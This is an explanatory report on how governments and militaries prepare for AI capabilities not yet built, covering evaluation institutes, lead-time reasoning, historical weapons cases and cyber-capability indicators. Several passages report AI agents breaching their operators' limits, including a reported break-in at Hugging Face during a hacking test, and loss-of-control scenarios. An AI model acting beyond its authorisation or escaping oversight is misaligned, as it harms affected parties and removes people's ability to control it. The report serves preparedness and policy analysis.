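# How governments and militaries prepare for new AI capabilities before they arrive

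## What readiness for an AI capability that does not yet exist means

Readiness means having people, powers, plans and equipment in place before an event calls for them. Governments prepare in this way for floods, epidemics and wars, and some have begun to prepare for artificial intelligence (AI) systems that do not exist yet. The US defence law for 2026 orders the Pentagon to make policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). These future systems might run cyberattacks without help, guide an amateur through making a weapon, or act outside human control.

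In this field, "capability" can mean something an AI system can do, such as completing a network attack unaided, or something a government can do in a crisis (a response capability), such as ordering a data centre to stop running a model. Readiness for a future AI capability consists largely of response capabilities built in advance.

Disaster managers and soldiers have worked with the idea of readiness for much longer. UNDRR's *Preparedness* (2017), from the glossary of the United Nations disaster-reduction office, lists contingency plans, stockpiles, arrangements for coordination and evacuation, training and exercises as parts of preparing, supported by institutions, law and money. The glossary uses "readiness" to mean the ability to respond quickly and appropriately when needed. The Pentagon distinguishes a force's ability to "Fight Tonight" from its ability to fight later, against both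 forecast and unforecast threats, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) raises the question "readiness for what?" That question is unusually hard to answer for future AI. The UN definition covers disasters that are "likely, imminent or current", and a flood planner has records of past river levels, but there are no records of an AI capability that no system has yet shown.

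### Models, tests and institutes

Planners start from frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a later stage, when AI matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. The US defence law mentions AGI but doesn't define it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, notes that an earlier draft required "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". People could still disagree about what "potential" and "most" mean, and several dangerous developments might occur while a government waited for agreement that AGI had arrived. Narrower AI capabilities are better to plan for because people can test for them.

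A test of this kind, called a dangerous-capability evaluation, checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as help to make a pathogen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry example from October 2026. The company Scale AI, working with the US government's testing centre, wrote 600 questions to measure "uplift", the help a model gives beyond what its user already knows. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, the best about two thirds, and they usually answered even after flagging a question as open to harmful use. These results do not prove that a novice could make a weapon, because the test scores answers rather than finished products. An evaluation also requires an existing model, so it gives warning only between the test and the time when that model, or one like it, reaches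 people who would misuse it.

Governments have set up institutes to do this work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before release. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) records that the government changed the institute's name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025 to stress security. A minister told the UK Parliament that the institute's concerns were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that its partners included the defence ministry's science laboratory.

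The US counterpart, housed in the standards agency NIST, has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), presumably because an executive order told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports the order. The centre tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see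 what the model itself can do. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and in November 2026 it had no permanent head, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### Misuse, loss of control and military use

Governments prepare for three different things, and each asks something different of them.

One concern is harmful use of AI by criminals, terrorists or hostile states. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that potent threats used to require a great deal of talent, material or time, and that AI reduces the need for all three. They acknowledge that AI does not so far seem to let small groups threaten a nation's survival, and that they have found no satisfactory answer if it one day does.

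Accidents and loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside human control and is hard or impossible to stop. Lesser accidents have already happened. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of hacking skill. US agencies now call such events "control incidents". The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that in these incidents, agents breach their operator's limits or oversight by taking significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker told them to take. An operator can hope to end a control incident by shutting the agents down, but in a loss of control that fails. Generous and colleagues argue that threats of retaliation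 would probably fail too, because such a system may not weigh punishment as a human enemy does.

Readiness also covers military use, by a country's own forces or a rival's. A defence ministry wants an AI capability early, with the doctrine and trained people to use it, and fears that the other side will have it first. Generous and colleagues suggest that a gap of several months could give a massive strategic advantage, and that the gap might itself lead to strikes on AI infrastructure.

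One AI capability can fall under all three headings. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, with the right tools and access, the company's new model Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company planned safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised action by the model itself, while a military cyber command would see the same skills as a weapon.

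### The lead-time condition

Lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the arrival of what it warns of. Preparation succeeds only if

lead time > time to recognise the warning + time to decide + time to build the response.

In a hypothetical case, a government institute tests an unreleased model in January and finds that it can complete nearly every step of an attack on the control systems of waterworks. Analysts expect that in twelve months criminals will have a model that can complete every step. Officials need two months to check the result and agree on its meaning. Ministers then need four months to find the money and decide which department is in charge, and the waterworks need another nine to fit manual overrides and train crews. These preparations take fifteen months in total, so the country would be exposed for three months.

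Suppose instead that ministers had agreed the year before which test result would release the money, and that the waterworks had already signed contracts with suppliers. Deciding would then take one month and building six. These shorter steps would reduce the total to nine months, leaving three to spare. But if a foreign company published a comparable model in August, seven months after the warning, the overrides would be two months late.

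The calculation is simple, but its inputs are hard to know. A government learns the true lead time only when it has run out, so it has to plan for a range of lead times. If no warning comes, it can rely only on the response capabilities it already has. Unfinished preparations still provide some protection, as when only half the waterworks have overrides by the time the AI capability arrives.

When a capability counts as having arrived also depends on the kind of danger. A criminal attack becomes possible once the criminal has access to a suitable model. Loss of control can happen earlier, while the model is still inside the company. OpenAI acknowledges that unauthorised action is a danger during development as well as after release. Military use may come much later, when a force has the system working in the field.

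Developers can lengthen the time governments have to prepare. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and it paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. These voluntary delays also gave outsiders more time. A government can count on such a pause only if it has the power to order one or a firm agreement that provides for one.

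### Why AI strains the condition

Governments tend to start recognising new AI capabilities late because private firms build the systems. Governments funded or helped to develop many earlier technologies, so they knew about them early. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that frontier AI is relatively opaque to the US government, with companies holding critical information. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that technical expertise is also concentrated in a handful of firms, and that voluntary sharing will probably not be enough as those firms come to have more to lose from openness.

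OpenAI's own risk ratings give an idea of how fast AI capabilities advance. On 5 February 2026, its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) announced the first launch that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. About seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the next level up. The public had 25 days' notice of the second rating. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

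These are one company's categories, and in February OpenAI rated its model High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. If it had not, the rise from High to Critical took less time than the dates suggest. For comparison, the defence law took nine months from proposal to enactment by AGORA's dates, and the Pentagon's first report under the law's section on future AI is due on 31 January 2027, five months after the Critical rating.

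A second difficulty is that one model serves many uses. GPT‑5.3‑Codex is a programming model, yet OpenAI treated it as High in biology as well as in cybersecurity. A health ministry, a cyber agency and an army may therefore all need to understand the same release, and each may see only its own part. Restrictions can also affect more than one use. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards can interrupt legitimate work, including network defense.

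Software also spreads faster than most weapons. A trained model is a set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. CSET judges that leading American models are vulnerable to theft by the Chinese state, and that even developing the option to secure some weights against state-level attackers could take years. Other countries may not need to steal a model. Generous and colleagues observe that openly released models are not far behind those of the leading firms, and that the United States cannot control what foreign nations release.

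Budgets and procurement make this difficult. Generous and colleagues write that defence planners have relied on weapons programmes and science advancing in step. Builders began the first of the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Their example from science is the prediction of protein structures. Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, predictions would have reached near-experimental accuracy in the 2070s, but the AI system AlphaFold reached it within a few years.

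The example shows how badly a forecast from past trends can fail. It does not show that AI will advance weapons as suddenly as it advanced protein research, and the authors know of no AI breakthrough so far with the potential to undermine US military superiority. The time needed to respond also varies. A company can restrict access to a model in days, but building submarines, passing laws and training people takes years.

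### What readiness is not

A good forecast gives a government more warning, but it does not meet the other requirements for readiness. A ministry could correctly predict the month an AI capability will arrive and still be unprepared because it has no money or legal authority to respond.

A military can also use a lot of AI without being ready for more capable systems. Kraus describes a Pentagon drive to become an "AI-first" force, under a strategy holding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is how reliably a system behaves as its makers intend). Generous and colleagues make a real case for adoption, arguing that a state cannot know what rivals might discover with thousands of AI agents unless it tries using them itself. But staff who are comfortable with today's models may still have no plan for a much stronger one, and each network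 that comes to depend on AI can fail if the AI does.

A company's safety policy is useful evidence of what the company will do, but it is voluntary, and CSET notes that competition may push firms to release models that exceed their own risk limits. Such a policy also doesn't bind foreign competitors or put doctors on standby. CNAS doubts that firms have the security expertise or the commercial incentive to manage national risks, but it also warns against basing policy on speculative fears alone.

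### The functions that make up readiness

CNAS divides the government's work into situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response. The lead-time condition gives a finer division. Someone has to see the AI capability coming, using indicators (observable signs that a threat is nearer than before) and the record of earlier weapons. Someone also has to get the facts from the companies, which shortens the time needed to recognise a warning. Officials can decide faster if they have already set thresholds, which are levels of AI capability or risk that trigger a stated action.

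Since nobody knows which AI capability will come first, planners need response capabilities that work in many scenarios, and the law has to specify who may use them and on what evidence. Armed forces have to adapt their doctrine, training and procurement, both to use new systems and to fight opponents who have them. Exercises then test whether the plan's timelines are realistic. Rivals watch these preparations, and if they mistake a defensive measure for the start of an attack, they may speed up their own programmes, which leaves everyone less time to prepare.

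## How states foresaw or missed earlier new weapons

Before AI, governments had to prepare for untried weapons from chemistry, nuclear physics and rocketry. Many of the records are now open, so historians can compare what officials knew on a given date with what they did about it. Somebody usually foresaw the weapon, but whether the warning helped depended on who heard it and what equipment existed by then.

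### Chlorine at Ypres, April 1915

On the afternoon of 22 April 1915, German troops north of Ypres, in Belgium, opened more than 5,800 cylinders of chlorine. The wind carried about 150 tonnes of the gas over the French trenches, according to *The massive use of poison gas*, a French government history page from Chemins de mémoire. The French had no protection against gas. Over 1,000 of them died, according to Scientific American's *A War of Poison Gas, 1915*, and the rest ran, leaving a gap in the Allied line that History of War's *Second battle of Ypres, 22 April-25 May 1915* puts at 8,000 yards.

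Allied commanders had been receiving warnings for nearly four weeks before the attack. On 28 March a British raiding party found cylinders in front of the German trenches at Zillebeke. On 9 April *The Times* reported that the Germans meant to asphyxiate British soldiers with gas. Four days later Private August Jaeger deserted to the French 11th Division, described the coming attack and named the stretch of front where it would take place. A Belgian agent reported that the German army had urgently ordered 20,000 mouth protectors from a factory in Ghent. EBSCO's reference article on the battle also mentions a second deserter and airmen who noticed the cylinders.

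Each of these signs could be doubted on its own. A deserter might be lying, and an army would also order mouth protectors if it feared a gas attack rather than planned one. General Ferry, who commanded the 11th Division, passed Jaeger's account to the neighbouring British and Canadian units and up his own chain of command, where officers were sceptical. No Allied headquarters yet had a gas staff, so nobody was responsible for judging whether the threat was real, or for finding masks if it was. *Infamous German deserter 51st Reserve Divsion* (Gilinsky, 2010) recounts that Ferry published the story in 1930, naming Jaeger, and that a German court sentenced Jaeger to ten years in prison two years later.

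The nine days between Jaeger's desertion and the attack were too few to design a mask, but chlorine dissolves in water, so a wet cloth over the mouth gives some protection. An order to keep cloths and buckets in the trenches would have cost almost nothing. Once the attack had removed all doubt, the British issued cotton pads within days and chemically treated hoods within about eleven weeks, by early July. Jones, in *Walking the Five Battles of Ypres, 28th September*, credits British scientists with defeating both chlorine and phosgene, a deadlier gas. They had treated the hoods against phosgene before the Germans first used it on British troops that December.

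The Germans were not ready to exploit their own chlorine gas attack at Ypres either. While they waited for the right wind, their commanders sent the reserves for the offensive to the Russian front, so when the French line broke, there were too few men to push through it. Canadian and British troops closed the gap. The Canadian War Museum's *The Second Battle of Ypres and the first chlorine gas attack* (2015) says that day began two races, one to develop chemical weapons and the other to protect against them.

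### The atomic bomb and the German rival

In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls, two physicists at Birmingham, worked out that a bomb using uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite. Nobody had yet separated enough of the material to test the idea, but *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940) also advised the British government on what to do about such a weapon.

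In their March 1940 memorandum, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls reasoned that it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was already building a uranium bomb, since the theory was in published journals. A separation plant might be too small to attract attention. No shelter would protect people on a large scale, and they thought the most effective reply was the threat of a similar bomb. They expected no warning before Germany had the weapon, and separating the uranium would take several months at best, so a government that waited for proof of a German bomb would start too late.

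Meanwhile, they suggested, intelligence officers could look for activity at the uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia, for German purchases of uranium abroad, and for Klaus Clusius, the Munich professor who had invented the best method of separation. They wanted squads with radiation meters and lead-plated vehicles to find contaminated ground and keep people out of it. They also wanted the government to keep their paper secret, because a rumour might set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines".

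Frisch and Peierls put the critical size, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that will explode, at about a pound. For a bare sphere it is roughly 50 kilograms, about a hundred times as much. This was the one point on which they had admitted real uncertainty. The National Archives' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* credits their paper with a role in setting up the MAUD Committee, the group of scientists who examined the idea of a uranium bomb for the British government. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible, that it would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235, and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. The first uranium bomb was ready in the summer of 1945, and it came from a far larger American programme. The British scientists were badly wrong about quantities and dates, but they were right that governments had to take the idea seriously.

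Scientists on the American atomic bomb project had less reason to worry about Germany than they supposed. In July 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned of a "real danger of bombardment by the Germans within the next few months" with radioactive material. In *Fears of a German dirty bomb*, Wellerstein (2013) found from archival records that Compton's scientists assumed Germany was ahead and already had a reactor running. By autumn 1942 the project had placed radiation alarms in its offices in five American cities and trained a few officers to use them.

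In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, sent word to General Dwight Eisenhower, who was about to invade Normandy, that Germany might use radioactive weapons against his troops. The resulting plan, Operation Peppermint, kept radiation detectors in Britain, ready to move at short notice. Teams rehearsed with them on beaches and checked craters left by German bombs for radioactivity. Doctors received a letter that described radiation sickness as a mild disease of unknown cause and asked them to report cases. The detectors found nothing. Germany never had radioactive weapons, and its scientists had not built a working reactor by the end of the war.

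Peppermint was still a sensible precaution, since it used few instruments and officers to cover a danger the Allies could not yet rule out. WordDisk's *Operation Peppermint* records that survey teams later used the equipment to assess fallout. But it might not have worked. Eisenhower wrote in May 1944 that he had briefed no British or American commander in the landings, and he acknowledged that this was not really enough to counter an attack. He could not tell them more without hinting at the Allied bomb. Wellerstein concludes that secrecy about the bomb got in the way of preparing for such an attack.

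The Allies had also looked for the weapon their own scientists were thinking about. One of Wellerstein's readers, citing Harris and Paxman's history *A Higher Form of Killing* (1982), points out that Germany was secretly making nerve gas. The Allies learned about it only when they captured a munitions dump in April 1945, and they had not prepared the Normandy troops for it.

American intelligence did correct its mistake about the bomb itself. The government gave Groves control of all atomic intelligence in the summer of 1943. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) describes how his teams followed the advancing armies and captured scientists, ore and thousands of research documents. By late 1944 they had evidence that Germany was far behind. Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) attributes the success to an organisation that collected the facts, analysed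 them and got leaders to believe the result. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), by the CIA historian Steury, says the German physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but that is hard to reconcile with Houghton's account or Wellerstein's.

### The Soviet test of August 1949

After the war the United States dismantled much of this organisation. Houghton writes that American leaders assumed they had years, perhaps decades, to replace it before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

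The American forecasts survive in declassified documents. Burr (2009) edited a collection of these documents for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, and Steury traced the forecasts from 1946 onwards. Most of the forecasts came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), the CIA's analytical branch, or from an interagency committee on nuclear intelligence.

| Date of estimate | Produced by | Earliest possible bomb | Most probable date |
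|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | ORE | 1950–53, as a single range | none given |
| 15 December 1947 | ORE | "almost certain" not before 1951 | none given; doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | CIA director, for President Truman | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | interagency committee | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 13 July 1949 | Air Force intelligence, with other agencies | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
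| 24 August 1949 | CIA | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| 20 September 1949 | ORE | not stated in Burr's summary | mid-1953 |

Three weeks after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and three days before Truman announced the test, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates issued its last estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb. Its analysts were so cut off from scientific intelligence that they repeated the date they had predicted before, while other officials were examining the fallout from the test.

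The size of the error depends on which column of dates is used. Admiral Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told Congress that it was only "a few months", and the test did come ten months before the earliest possible date. But it came almost four years before the most probable date, and a senator read that figure back to him. Houghton conflates the two dates by describing 1953 as the "earliest probable date" in the American consensus. The original wording, in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, gives mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a bomb was "remotely possible".

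Steury observes that the forecasts also became more precise as they became less accurate. A State Department cover note (1949) presented the July 1949 estimate as the first to support earlier educated guesses with "positive reliable intelligence". The new evidence of a large heavy-water programme and a plant that seemed designed to extract plutonium did show progress, but the committee left mid-1950 as the earliest date.

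#### Why the estimates were late

The analysts had started with the Soviet Union's supply of uranium ore. Prewar geological surveys indicated that the country had little ore and none of high quality, and Western governments had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts then used the American programme as a timetable to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb. Steury notes that this made no allowance for spying, captured German scientists, or the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

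Better evidence had reached them early. In December 1946 an engineer from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Lowenhaupt, in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, remembered it as the lead he and his colleagues in atomic intelligence had been waiting for. Very pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons of calcium a month, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. In July 1947 three railway wagons of the Bitterfeld calcium went to a Soviet uranium works near Moscow.

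In a June 1947 report, Western analysts wrote that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors, but they set the idea aside because they estimated that the Soviets did not have enough uranium to run them. The Soviets were already mining uranium deposits in the Urals that Western intelligence did not know about. The report also gave January 1950 as the "absolute lower limit" for when the Soviets could have a single bomb, assuming they progressed as fast as the Americans had, but the Soviets tested one four months before that date.

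The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE) had a group of physicists and engineers whose job was to estimate when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Steury suggests that the group trusted geological data more than reports from spies, and that its superiors had other worries, such as the Berlin blockade. None of the about 80 estimates that ORE wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb.

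#### How the Air Force found the test

Detecting the test went much better than forecasting it. In September 1947 Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, ordered the air forces to build a system to detect foreign atomic activity. Scientists practised on debris from American tests, and an interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949.

On 3 September 1949 a weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska trapped dust on its filters, and technicians found that it was radioactive. This was the system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. On 9 September Hillenkoetter told Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" over the North Pacific, in a report that Foreign Policy later published. After more flights, laboratories dated the debris and identified it as coming from a plutonium bomb. The Navy also found traces in rainwater it had been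 collecting in Alaska and Washington since April. The Americans alerted Britain, which sent up special flights. Britain's next routine flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed the cloud.

The network had been working for only a few months. If the Air Force had timed it for the most probable date of a Soviet bomb, no filters would have been in the air that September. Britain had likewise built its radar stations before the bombers came. A detection system takes a year or two to build, far longer than it takes to revise a forecast, so planners have to start early enough to have it ready by the earliest plausible date.

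Truman told the public on 23 September 1949 that other nations' development of the bomb "was to be expected" (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*). His intelligence officers were less calm. A month later, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) compared the explosion with the July forecast and acknowledged the contrast. In early October, Air Force intelligence had already credited the Soviets with the ability to deliver atomic bombs to the north-western United States, although, according to Burr, they had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951. Within a decade, American forecasters had overrated Germany, underrated the Soviet Union and then overrated it.

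### Sputnik, 1957

A rocket that could put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit could also carry a warhead between continents. The Soviet launch on 4 October 1957 shocked the American public, and newspapers blamed the CIA for not warning of it. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley use declassified documents to show that the CIA had given plenty of warning.

In September 1954 a senior CIA official, Richard Bissell, wrote that launching a small satellite within three years was "almost certainly feasible". A national estimate in December 1955 judged that the Soviets could launch one by 1958, and another in March 1957 concluded that they could do so that year. In July 1957 the CIA received a report that a Soviet scientist had named September or October, but the agency still had no firm date. On 30 September it published a report suggesting that a launch was not imminent,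 because a Soviet scientist had said that the satellite was still being tested.

Intelligence officers distinguish strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to change policy or build defences, from tactical warning, which gives the time of the event. President Eisenhower had strategic warning of a Soviet satellite and took it into account in choosing an American one. In 1955 his administration picked a Navy project, Vanguard, over an Army proposal that was supposed to be ready a year sooner. He wanted better instruments, and he wanted to keep the satellite separate from secret missile work. He also hoped that a scientific satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries in space, which reconnaissance satellites would need later. He did not think he was in a race, although his advisers warned him about prestige and one called it "a race that we cannot afford to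 lose".

The preparation did not reassure the public, because Eisenhower would not reveal what he had learned about Soviet missiles from American spy planes, and the CIA had briefed only a few senior members of Congress. When he said that Sputnik did not worry him, the press did not believe him, and the alarm contributed to claims of a "missile gap" that persisted after the satellite was gone. In November, CIA director Allen Dulles advised Eisenhower to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower decided against it.

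Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, so their account calls for some caution. Houghton, the historian of atomic intelligence, told Code and Dagger (*CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents*, 2017) that agencies sometimes write papers like these to protect themselves. He thought Eisenhower's grasp of the bigger picture may have blinded him to the public reaction. At the time, one agency review found that the March 1957 estimate rested more on educated guesses than on facts, and another admitted that the analysts had predicted what the Soviets could do but not that they would do it.

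### How far the nuclear comparison holds for AI

Writers on AI often turn to the atomic bomb for guidance. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about powerful technologies in general, and found that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role. Operation Peppermint supports this finding. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need.

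This argument has some merit, because training a frontier model takes many chips and a lot of electricity, and both are hard to hide. But the uranium estimates show the risk of relying on such counts. American analysts measured one scarce input, assumed they knew how efficiently the other side could use it, and trusted the result over direct evidence of what the Soviets were building. A government that counted only chips could make the same mistake if a developer found a way to train a strong model with fewer.

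Stealing an AI model also gets a thief further than stealing a bomb design. Soviet spies stole American bomb designs, which Burr says saved a year or two. But Soviet engineers still had to mine uranium and build reactors, and they could not test the bomb without putting debris into the air. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, and the copying may leave no trace outside the company's own network.

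Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, reject the analogy because, they argue, no single event would mark the arrival of AGI in the way that a test explosion proves a nuclear bomb works. Even the builders may not know what they have. The physicists of 1945 were trying to make a bomb, whereas an AI company trains a model and then tests it to find out what it can do, as OpenAI did with Astra. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI*, also reject an international AI agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate.

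These writers are partly answering different questions. The nuclear comparison is a poor guide to what a detector for AI would look like, but American intelligence's mistakes of 1949 came mostly from people and institutions, and an AI institute could repeat all of them. The institute would have an advantage that American intelligence lacked, because many of the firms that build frontier models are in friendly countries, where officials can ask for information or require it by law.

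The chlorine of 1915 may be the closer parallel in one respect. German factories already made it in bulk for industrial use, so the Allies could not infer an attack from its existence. The useful evidence was of a plan to use it: cylinders in the trenches, an order for mouth protectors, and an account from a man who had seen the preparations.

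## Early-warning indicators for AI capabilities

In April 1915 Allied officers had reports of the cylinders, the mouth protectors and the deserter, but no procedure for combining them. American intelligence agencies developed one in the early Cold War, when they feared another Pearl Harbor, and called it indications and warning. Cynthia Grabo worked on strategic warning for the US government from 1949 to 1980 and wrote a classified textbook on the method. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) is a shorter version for the public.

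Analysts list the steps an enemy must take, or probably will take, before it attacks. An army has to supply its forces, move them or put them on alert, and give the order. The analysts break each step into observable signs, so "mobilisation" alone may take up a dozen entries. They give the list to the people who collect information, then check incoming reports against it. Grabo calls an expected step an indicator, and evidence that the step is happening an indication. "The enemy will store fuel near the border" is an indicator, and a photograph of new fuel tanks there is an indication.

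The entries on an indicator list come from logic and long precedent, the enemy's military doctrine, and how it behaved in recent crises. Agencies once sorted them by how long before an attack they should appear, but gave this up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had been waiting at the border since early May. In 1956, the Soviet army took only a few days to prepare to crush the Hungarian revolt.

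Grabo had modest hopes for the lists. She expected only a fraction of the entries to occur even in a major crisis, and collectors to see fewer still. Many field offices kept the list in a safe and never looked at it. She called the list "a tool but not a panacea" and thought that analysts might gain most from writing it. Policymakers also have to believe the result. Analysts using the method forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and the Chinese intervention that followed, but hardly anyone believed them.

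A 2019 presentation for the Casualty Actuarial Society, an association of insurance mathematicians, rates the usefulness of indicators by their timeliness and diagnosticity. An indicator gets the top mark for timeliness if it appears more than six months before the event, and the bottom mark if less than a week before. Diagnosticity is how well it predicts one particular future rather than several. A comparison of AI indicators shows that the two often conflict.

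### A worked list for autonomous cyberattack

In an autonomous cyberattack, an AI system finds its way through a network and does damage there without a person guiding each step. A government might draw up the following list for this kind of attack.

| What has to happen | Sign to look for | Who collects it | When to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gathers the computing power to train a stronger model | Chip orders, new data centres, electricity contracts | Trade and energy ministries | Every quarter |
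| A model can turn a software flaw into a working attack | Scores on tests that use recently discovered flaws | AI institute | At each release and major update |
| A model can cross a whole network unaided | Completed attacks on a simulated network | AI institute and cyber agency | At each release and major update |
| A model can do this while people defend the network | Completed attacks on a defended simulation | AI institute and cyber agency | At each release and major update |
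| Attackers get hold of such a model | Theft, failed safeguards, or a comparable model that anyone can download | Counterintelligence and AI institute | Every month |
| Attackers can afford to run it | Cost of each successful attack in tests | AI institute | With each test |
| The model attacks a real target | Logs in which an AI agent chooses the steps | Cyber agency, police and companies | Continuously |

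Grabo was watching one adversary, and she held that an extraordinary military build-up was often the best evidence of its intentions. On this list, by contrast, a company can bring about the first few steps without meaning any harm, and a criminal who took no part in them can then use the result. There is also little record of past attacks to draw on, so tests have to take its place.

The order isn't fixed either. If a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can download them the same day. They could also attack a poorly defended target before any model can beat a good security team.

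### The British measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published detailed measurements of what models can do in cyberattacks. In one set of tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system, for example by attacking a website or working out how a program operates without seeing its source code. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that the model would complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, this was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

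To compare models over time, AISI gives each one 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per task. It then fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date. In November 2025 the curve implied that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models that reason step by step appeared. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

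Two newer models then far exceeded both trends. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Each of these tasks takes an expert at least eight hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and on the last one too when AISI removed the token limit. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models. AISI could not tell whether the two results showed a new, faster trend or a single jump. It had only those six long tasks, none longer than 12 hours, and few human timings for them.

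Other researchers have found similar rates with other tasks. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering tests by METR, a research non-profit, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested offensive hacking with help from ten security professionals. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

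#### Lead time to an eightfold increase

Suppose today's best model can reliably complete one-hour tasks, and officials expect serious trouble when a model can complete eight-hour tasks. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings, so the lead time is three times the doubling time.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Lead time to an eightfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, since 2019 | 9.8 months | 29.4 months |
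| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 24 months |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 17.1 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 14.1 months |
| METR's software tests, without Mythos Preview | 4.2 months | 12.6 months |

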